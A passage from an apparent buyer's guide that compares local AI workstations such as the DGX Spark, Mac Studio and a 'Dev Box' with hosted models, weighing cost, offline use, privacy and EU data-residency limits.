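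With the DGX Spark, a Linux developer can use AI tools that have no Windows version and can connect a second unit. The Mac Studio has more memory bandwidth but can't run CUDA, so it is less suitable for training models with Nvidia's software. For a Mac owner, the relevant price is that of a version with 128 GB of memory, since the basic model probably has much less.

AMD's machine has slightly less bandwidth than the GB10 and can't run CUDA. But its x86 processor runs ordinary Windows programs without emulation, which could matter more than AI speed to a company with old plug-ins or drivers.

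### When is it worth paying more?

Predictable cost is a weak reason to buy the machine, because a spending limit on the agent or the account can stop runaway cloud bills for free. Without a limit, an agent that got stuck repeating a 70,000-token call every ten seconds for eight hours, with 2,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens each time, would spend about $143 on Fable 5.2 or about $17 on the hosted Qwen model. A fixed purchase is more useful to a university lab or a department that gets its money once and can't commit to monthly bills.

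Offline work is a better reason to buy the Dev Box, because cloud models need an internet connection. The Dev Box could be useful on a research ship or in a factory that keeps its computers off the internet. An RTX Spark laptop makes more sense for someone who travels, because it has a battery and a screen.

At ten repairs per working day, the hosted Qwen model would cost about $830 over three years, while the Dev Box would cost about $6,040 with electricity. The privacy of working locally would therefore cost roughly $145 a month more, before subtracting the machine's resale value. That is small next to a developer's salary, and a company that handles medical records or a client's unreleased product may gladly pay it. Someone whose employer already accepts a cloud provider's privacy terms would get very little for the extra money.

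A company may also have to keep certain data off shared model hosts. In late November, for instance, OpenRouter couldn't guarantee that requests to Qwen3.8 27B would stay within the European Union, which could rule it out for a US company with European customers' data. The company could instead rent an H100 for its own use, which would cost $3,000 to $5,600 a year for 2,000 working hours at $1.50 to $2.80 an hour. Compared with that, the Dev Box would break even in one to two years, although the H100 would be much faster and could serve more people.
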